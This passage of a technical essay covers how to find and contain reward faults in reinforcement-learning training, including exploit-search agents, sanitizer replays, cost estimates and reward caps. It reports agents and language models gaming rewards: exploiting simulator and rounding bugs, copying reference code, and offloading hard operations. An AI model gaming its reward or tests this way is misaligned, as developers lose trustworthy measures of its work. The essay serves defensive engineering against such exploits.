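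Of twenty ordinary training runs with different random seeds, nine ended with one strategy and eleven with another. A designer who treated these runs as independent tests would greatly overestimate how much of the game the runs covered. The team's own method trains one agent after another and withholds the reward for any shot of the same type as an earlier agent's and within 2 metres of it. In 30 rounds, which took 48 hours on one computer, it found 19 strategies that met the team's minimum scoring rate. When the team first ran the method, six of its strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

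In the study, runs with different seeds found partly different strategies, so Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from a second run does not show that a repair worked. Some agents also scored without shooting, which the program that recorded known strategies was not written to handle. A search for new faults still depends on which strategies its designer counts as different.

For the energy meter, the designer could start each rollout at a random reading of up to 100,000 J and reward an agent for the number of bits lost in the subtraction. Rewarding it only when the division fails would recreate the MountainCar problem, because the agent would learn nothing until it hit the fault by chance. Once the agent found a first fault, the designer would repair the meter or stop rewarding that subtraction, and train again. An agent trained on the real reward may have no incentive to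 trigger some of these faults, so the designer should also compute how much real reward each fault yields.

Developers of AI agents now search their training environments in a similar way, although the faults there are mostly leaked answers and weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that used one agent to look for exploits and another to repair them, and found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks exploitable. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a "hack agent" found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. The agent searched again after each round of repairs, repeatedly exposing further weaknesses until it found no more.

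That end point is specific to one searcher. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online business for testing agents, distinguishes between "no current model exploits this" and "no optimizer can profit from this". Its developers keep a test for every exploit they have closed. A baseline that tries all of these exploits now scores 0.04 on average, against 0.46 to 0.76 for honest trading strategies, which shows that the known exploits are no longer profitable. The equivalent for the energy meter is a permanent test that adds 0.003 J to a reading of 100,000 J and checks the resulting reward.

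*Avalon-M1* (2026) suggests that many problems can remain after an audit. Its developers examined their environments before training, but found that "the real test came during training". Over the run, they audited the rollouts that training produced and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks, so the number of exploits is lower. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar pattern in hide-and-seek agents, which kept finding new physics bugs after researchers had fixed earlier ones.

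## Keeping numerical checks on during training

A test before training runs on inputs that a designer or a search program chose. During training, the policy supplies the inputs, and it keeps returning to whatever earns reward. As the robot in the energy-meter example becomes more efficient, more of its steps are too small for the meter to register. A check that stays on during training covers those later steps too. Courbet designed NSan to be fast enough for routine use in unit tests, which repeat the same inputs every time. In a training run, it would check inputs that shift towards higher reward.

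No published account appears to describe a reinforcement-learning run that kept a sanitizer or floating-point traps on throughout, although a team could have done this without writing about it. The nearest equivalent is mjlab's NaN guard, but it is off by default and stops after its first report.

Permanent checks are easier to find in other kinds of model training. The Kempner Institute's *NaN detection* describes software that tests the loss at every training step. Each GPU contributes a 1 if its loss is invalid and a 0 otherwise, so a sum above zero means at least one loss is invalid. This adds four bytes of communication per step, far less than the gradients the GPUs already exchange. By contrast, Lightly's *Model Instability Debugging* documents a tool that examines every weight, input and output of the network. The tool makes training about three times slower, and Lightly advises turning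 it off once it has produced a report.

The proposed design below runs lightweight checks on every step and compute-intensive checks on a few rollouts. Its parts come from tools that developers built for other purposes.

### A tiered design

1. On every step, the training program checks that each term of the reward is finite and within a plausible range. If the simulator or reward function runs on a CPU with exception flags, the program tests those too.
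2. The program replays a random sample of rollouts, such as one in 1,000, under a shadow-value build.
3. It always replays the highest-scoring rollouts of each batch under the same build, along with any that failed a check in tier 1.

In PyTorch, the per-step check needs only a few lines:

```python
terms = torch.stack([speed, posture, effort])   # 3 terms, 4,096 robots
bad = ~((terms >= low) & (terms <= high))       # also true for NaN
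counts += bad.sum(dim=1)                        # failures per term
replay |= bad.any(dim=0)                        # robots to replay
```

`low` and `high` each hold one finite limit per term. The results stay on the GPU, and the program reads them once per batch, so the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU on every step. The check has to come before any cap on the terms.

A check that runs once per action can miss events within the action. In mjlab, one action may cover several physics steps, and a brief collision can begin and end before the program reads the contact sensor. Setting the sensor's `history_length` to the number of physics steps per action keeps the forces from every step.

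The timing of a check within a step also matters. mjlab computes rewards before it refreshes derived quantities such as body positions, so these quantities are one physics step old at that point. If a 35 kg robot is rising at 3 m/s and a physics step lasts 0.005 s, the recorded height is 1.5 cm too low and the potential energy about 5 J too low. An energy check that starts at that moment and ends at the top of the jump would show a gain of about 5 J that did not occur. Calling `sim.forward()` before the check removes the discrepancy but adds computation.

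### What the checks cost

If code that takes up a fraction *f* of training time becomes *k* times slower, and the program replays a fraction *p* of rollouts at *c* times their original cost, the extra training time is

f (k − 1) + p c.

Suppose the reward code takes 1 per cent of each step's time, and the simulator and reward code together take 60 per cent. A shadow-value build makes the reward code alone, or the two together, run 50 times slower, and a replayed rollout takes 100 times as long as the original.

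| What runs under the slower check | Calculation | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code, on every step | 0.01 × 49 | 49% |
| Simulator and reward code, on every step | 0.6 × 49 | 2,940% |
| Top 0.1% of rollouts, replayed | 0.001 × 100 | 10% |
| Top 0.1% and a random 0.1%, replayed | 0.002 × 100 | 20% |

The option in the first row is a poor choice because it slows training by half and still misses the energy meter's rounding, which happens in the simulator. The replays include the simulator and add less than half as much overhead.

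Checking fewer values in each rollout would save little time. When Courbet profiled seven optimized programs under NSan, the shadow arithmetic took between 40 and 83 per cent of the running time, and comparing values with their shadows took at most 1.6 per cent. Saving more time requires replaying fewer rollouts or shorter stretches of them. EFTSanitizer would suit replaying shorter stretches because it can start partway through a run.

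The 20 per cent figure also applies only if replays compete with training for the same processors. Suppose a GPU simulates 100,000 robot steps per second for training, while an otherwise idle CPU core simulates 10,000 without the sanitizer and 100 with it. Two such cores can replay 0.2 per cent of the rollouts, or 200 steps per second, with the sanitizer on and without slowing the GPU.

Replay results still arrive late. At this speed, a batch of 4,096 rollouts of 1,000 steps takes 41 seconds, and each replay takes 10 seconds. The program could delay the policy update until the four best rollouts have passed, which adds about a quarter to the time per batch if four cores share the work. Alternatively, it could update immediately and return to the previous policy if a replay shows that a reward was wrong. This is faster when faults are rare, but it requires keeping recent copies of the policy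 and optimizer state.

### Which rollouts to replay

Training reinforces an exploit only if it scores better than the alternatives, so the highest rewards in a batch are a natural place to look for one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) applies this idea to a language model that learns to write fast GPU code. When the reward jumps sharply, a second model examines the code for signs of exploiting the scoring system. It also receives the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits, which the team updates whenever it detects a new one. This check looks for cheating in the code rather than numerical errors, but it likewise reserves a compute-intensive examination for unusually high rewards.

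Selecting by score works less well when the fault raises scores only slightly. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and a fault affects 10 per cent of rollouts at random.

| Extra score from the fault | Faulty share of a random sample | Faulty share of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | 74% |
| 60 | 10% | Nearly 100% |

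A gain of 0.005 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to the 5 points in the first row. With a gain of this size, replaying the best rollouts finds the fault only about twice as often as replaying random ones. The learning algorithm can still reinforce the gain, because small differences matter when it averages over many batches.

Some exploits also raise scores substantially without producing the highest scores in the batch. A robot on a steep slope might normally score 20 but use a fault to score 80, while robots on flat ground score 200. Many algorithms compare each score with the expected score from the same starting conditions, so they would strongly reinforce the behavior that scored 80.

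*Kevin* (2025), another project that trains language models to write GPU code, reports a similar effect. Its early, smaller models often copied the reference program instead of writing their own. When a model could not solve a task, these copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and normalizing the rewards reinforced them disproportionately. The training program should therefore rank rollouts by how far their reward exceeds the expected reward, as well as by total reward.

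The random sample is needed to catch faults that lower the reward, because these faults push a rollout down the ranking. If the energy meter gives 128 for a step that should earn 250, training may eliminate an efficient gait, and checking the high-scoring rollouts will not show why.

Random sampling is slow to find rare faults. If 1 per cent of rollouts contain a fault, it takes about 300 random replays, or 75 batches at four replays per batch, to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

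### Repeating the same rollout

A replay checks the original reward only if it reproduces the original rollout. RoboVerse's *Replayable episodes* describes a file format for this purpose. The format stores the physical state before every action without loss of precision, the actions, the names of the joints and bodies that the numbers refer to, and a record of what produced them.

Storing all of this for every rollout uses a lot of memory. With 100 state values and 12 actions per step, each stored in 32 bits, a batch of 4,096 rollouts of 1,000 steps produces 1.6 gigabytes of states and 0.2 gigabytes of actions. The program has to hold the data until the batch ends because it can't identify the highest-scoring rollouts before then. A deterministic simulator, which always returns the same results for the same inputs, can reproduce a rollout from just the starting state, the actions and any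 random numbers, such as those used to push the robot.

Whether a simulator is deterministic depends on the hardware as well as the engine. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* and the documentation of MuJoCo and Genesis World describe these limits:

| Simulator | Can it repeat a rollout exactly? |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo on the CPU | Yes, from a complete saved state |
| MuJoCo Warp on the CPU | Yes |
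| MuJoCo Warp on a GPU | Not guaranteed |
| PhysX in Isaac Lab, rigid bodies | Yes, on the same hardware and version |
| PhysX in Isaac Lab, cloth and soft bodies | Not guaranteed |
| Genesis World, from a saved state | Only to about 32-bit precision by default |

MuJoCo Warp's GPU results vary because many threads can add to the same total, in whatever order they finish. Suppose three threads add 100,000, 0.003 and 0.003 to a total that starts at zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 100,000 if the large number comes first and 100,000.0078 if it comes last. mjlab therefore warns that its training runs are not perfectly reproducible even with a fixed random seed.

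Small omissions from the saved state can also make a replay diverge from the original run. Leaving out the previous accelerations in MuJoCo has a negligible effect on one step, but in many systems the difference grows exponentially and soon leads to a different trajectory. In Isaac Lab, changing simulation parameters during a run can alter the order of GPU operations, so its developers strongly advise randomizing surface materials only during setup. This restricts designers who vary friction to make policies more robust.

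If a GPU simulation is not reproducible, the program can load the recorded state before every action and check one action at a time, so that differences don't build up. It must still carry the energy meter's shadow value over from one action to the next, or the check will miss the frozen meter.

Replaying a rollout in another version of the engine can hide an error. The original MuJoCo uses 64-bit numbers, so an energy meter would record each 0.003 J correctly, and a 32-bit rollout from MuJoCo Warp could pass its replay even though the reward used in training was wrong. Running MuJoCo Warp itself on the CPU keeps the 32-bit arithmetic, but Warp compiles its own code, so adding NSan would probably take considerable work.

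### When the instrumented build behaves differently

Even on the same processor, a shadow-value build can round differently from the build used in training. Compilers may reorder additions or use a different version of a function such as sine. They may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, as jorgeg94 explains in *Bitwise reproducibility in ocean models*. The combined instruction rounds once instead of twice.

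One rounding can decide whether the energy meter moves. For example, the simulator might add power × time to a reading of 100,000 J when the exact product is very slightly more than half the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers. With separate multiply and add instructions, the product may round to exactly half the spacing, which makes the sum a tie. The processor rounds a tie to the number whose last bit is zero, here the current reading, so the meter doesn't move. The combined instruction doesn't round the product first, so the sum is just past the tie and the meter advances. If the reward is distance divided by the change in the reading, a robot that moves 1 m earns infinity in the build with separate instructions and 128 in the build with the combined one.

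Gymnasium's documentation notes that the MuJoCo simulator's behaviour also changes slightly between versions because of the order of operations, and recommends using the same version for exact reproducibility.

The program should therefore compare the rewards from each replay with those in the training log. If they match and NSan reports nothing, the rollout has passed. If they differ, the replay has checked a different rollout, and the program should record "not reproduced". Rerunning the rollout in the ordinary build helps to find the cause. If that run matches the log, the instrumented build caused the difference; otherwise, the saved data or the simulator did. A person should examine any top-scoring rollout that repeatedly fails to reproduce, because its score may depend on the last bits of a calculation.

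### Alarms that nobody reads

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable log. At 100,000 steps per second, one false alarm in 100,000 steps adds up to 86,400 a day. The program can group alarms by reward term and source line and show one entry for each group. But Courbet points out that NSan may report the same error at a different place when a compiler merges one function into another, so an old fault can look new after a rebuild.

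Separate counters can distinguish isolated faults from persistent ones. The Kempner Institute's software counts total invalid losses over the whole run and consecutive invalid losses. For reward faults, comparing the average score of flagged rollouts with that of the others would be more useful. If the flagged rollouts score higher and their share is growing, the agent is probably learning the fault. If they score lower and their share is stable, the designer can look at them later.

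Simulator warnings should go into the same log. In C, a program can use `mju_setLogHandler` to install a handler that receives MuJoCo's warnings as structured messages and stores them with the current rollout number.

A person can still miss an important log entry, especially overnight, so the designer can set a rule in advance, such as pausing training if replays show errors of more than 5 per cent in the scores of two top rollouts in the same batch. Because a pause delays training, the rule should depend only on replays that reproduced the logged rewards, not on unconfirmed alarms.

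### Pressure on thresholds

A check that changes the reward protects the next update, but it also makes its threshold part of the task. Suppose the designer decides no real step can earn more than 150 and gives any step above that a reward of 0. With the meter at 100,000 J, the infinite case then earns nothing, so the agent stops producing it and the alarms stop.

The check still misses rounded energy readings. A robot that moves 1.17 m for 0.0117 J should earn 100, but the meter records only 0.0078 J, so the program computes 149.8, about 50 per cent too high. Training favours this behaviour because it earns almost the maximum reward without triggering the check.

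Capping the reward avoids the sudden drop at the threshold but still rewards the fault. With a cap of 150, an infinite reward becomes 150, which is as much as the designer thought the best behaviour could earn. The agent has no reason to stay below the threshold or to avoid the fault.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) caps a similar ratio. It rewards a language model for the speedup of its GPU code, which is the running time of a sequential program divided by that of the GPU version. To keep extreme values from dominating training, it takes the logarithm of the speedup and limits the result to between −0.5 and 4, where 4 corresponds to a 16-fold speedup.

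Suppose a timing fault makes a program appear 1,000 times faster. Without the logarithm and the cap, it would earn 250 times as much reward as a real fourfold speedup. With them, it earns 4 and the real speedup earns 2, so the incentive to exploit the fault is much smaller but still there. *CUDA-L1* sets its clipping threshold at 1.5, on the grounds that running 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch's own code is already a significant improvement. A lower cap further reduces the gain from a fault, but it also weakens the incentive for real improvements beyond the cap.

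Pass-or-fail rules are harder for a model to game in small steps. The models in *Kevin* sometimes optimized only the simple operations in a task and left the computationally demanding ones to PyTorch. *Kevin* therefore gave a reward of 0 to any answer that contained a PyTorch functional operator. A model gains nothing under this rule by using slightly fewer of these operators, though it might find an exploit that the rule doesn't cover. Tests for NaN and infinity are also pass-or-fail, and training has to respond to those values anyway because the algorithm cannot learn from them.

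An alert is usually the better response to rewards that are finite but suspicious. It leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by staying just below the threshold, and the number of alerts remains a usable measure of the fault. But training keeps reinforcing the fault until someone intervenes. A cap on the reward can limit the damage in the meantime if the check examines the uncapped value.

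Alerts can still influence the policy through the designer's choices. If the designer trains twenty policies and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that policy may have faults the check doesn't detect. Shadow-value replays can test for this if the designer doesn't use their results to set rewards or choose between policies. A histogram of the rewards is another test that takes less compute. If many steps in the energy-meter example earn between 145 and 150, but few did earlier in training, the designer should replay those steps first.
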